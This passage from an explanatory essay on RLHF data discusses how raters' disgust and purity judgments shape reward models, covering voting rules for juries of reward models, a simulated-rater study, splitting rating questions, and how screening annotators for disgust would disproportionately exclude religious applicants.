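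The assistant proposes several answers, a jury of these individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. If 60% of the jury had the progressive's weights and 40% the conservative's, A would win if only first choices counted. Under Borda count, which standard RLHF uses implicitly, the compromise answer D would win with a score of 0.70, against 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B. The choice of voting rule can therefore determine whether users see the compromise.

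Instead of people or language models, Freedman used raters that were sets of weights, drawn at random around averages that Freedman chose by hand to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, and two separate copies of it scored them on the foundations. The copies gave identical scores 93% of the time, but copies of the same model could easily share a mistake about purity. GPT-4o had trouble recognizing purity in the study of AI-generated images.

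After 20 comparisons per simulated rater, the estimated weights put pairs of responses in the right order 86% to 91% of the time. This suggests that the method works when raters choose by the formula it assumes, as the simulated raters did, but real people may choose differently. For example, a single purity weight can't describe someone who cares a great deal about chastity and not at all about food taboos.

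The simulation also shows how much the voting rule can matter. When a jury drawn equally from the three centuries considered whether women should have the same rights as men, it usually chose an answer that said God had set man over woman under two of the voting rules. Under the other two, including Borda count, it usually chose one that supported giving the vote to women who had worked in wartime factories and hospitals.

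### Using different methods for different parts of an answer

Someone who thinks the rater's role decides whether disgust should count could follow Coyne's proposal to split the task into separate questions. Each question then needs its own way of combining answers:

| Question | Who answers | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response follow the company's policy on tone? | Trained raters with detailed guidelines | Take the majority label and treat disagreements as errors to fix |
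| Is it right about the risk of illness? | People with medical knowledge | Check disputed claims against the evidence |
| Would it offend readers? | A representative sample of users | Keep the percentage who say yes |
| Does it judge the family correctly? | Designers, experts or a representative panel | Decide beforehand whose judgment is final |

Röttger and colleagues explain that when raters apply guidelines, disagreement means that the guidelines are unclear or that a rater misapplied them. When raters report their own views, disagreement may be what the developer wants to measure, though it can also come from carelessness.

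Keeping the answers separate also makes the trade-offs explicit. Suppose a frank answer about a leaking colostomy bag scores 0.9 for accuracy and 30% of people find it unpleasant, while a vague one scores 0.5 and only 5% do. If the developer subtracts k times the unpleasantness from the accuracy, the frank answer wins as long as:

0.9 − 0.30k > 0.5 − 0.05k, or k < 1.6

Someone can defend or dispute a value of k. With a single overall comparison, each rater applies a private value and nobody records it.

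Recording what question each rater was answering may also have a technical benefit. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), training on a mixture of opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant patterns such as text formatting. Attaching a statement of what each preference was about helped avoid this. The experiments didn't involve moral disagreement, but a reward model trained on "B is better" from one rater and "A is better" from another might have similar trouble if the data doesn't show that they were answering different questions.

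### Who gets screened out

The main danger of rejecting applicants who score highest on a disgust questionnaire is that this would also reject particular religious and cultural groups. Stewart, Adams and Senior (2020) found in *The Effect of Trait and State Disgust on Fear of God and Sin* that people more easily disgusted by sexual matters were more afraid of sin, while people more easily disgusted by signs of disease were more afraid of God.

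*Pathogen disgust is associated with interpersonal bias among healthcare professionals* found no correlation between disgust at disease and religiosity, politics or gender, though it cites earlier research that did. The danger therefore depends partly on the questionnaire. Questions about sex would probably exclude more devout applicants than questions about mouldy food.

Atari and colleagues found that purity correlates with disgust sensitivity at 0.40 and with religiosity at 0.72. If disgust sensitivity and religiosity are related only through purity, the correlation between them is the product of these two, or about 0.29. As a rough estimate, assuming all three traits are normally distributed, rejecting the most easily disgusted fifth of applicants would remove about 32% of the most religious fifth and 10% of the least religious fifth. Rejecting the fifth with the highest purity scores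 would skew the pool far more, removing about 58% and 1% of those groups.

Screening out easily disgusted annotators would gain the developer little. Given the correlation of 0.23 that Donner and colleagues report between disgust sensitivity and harsh moral judgment, rejecting the most easily disgusted fifth would make the remaining pool only about 0.08 standard deviations more lenient on average. It would also exclude squeamish people who can set their feelings aside.

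Screening can have this effect even when nobody asks about disgust. If six of 20 test questions involved purity, an applicant who disagreed with the developers on those six and agreed on the rest would score 70%, below InstructGPT's 75% threshold. Chua and colleagues let people skip upsetting material, which is humane but could leave the most easily disgusted raters out of the comparisons where their reactions matter. The developer should at least record which comparisons each rater skipped.

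Testing raters for consistency may be safer in this respect. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, neither the importance of religion nor the psychological factor that included purity significantly predicted inconsistency. It covered only 97 raters and used the questionable theme-based measure, so a developer should check whether the same holds for repeated items.

A developer who wants to keep disgust out of the data could also screen labels instead of raters. If a rater says A is better reasoned and no more harmful, but picks B overall and calls A unpleasant, the developer can query or discard that label. The rater's other work stays in the data, including any sincere judgment that the meal was wrong.
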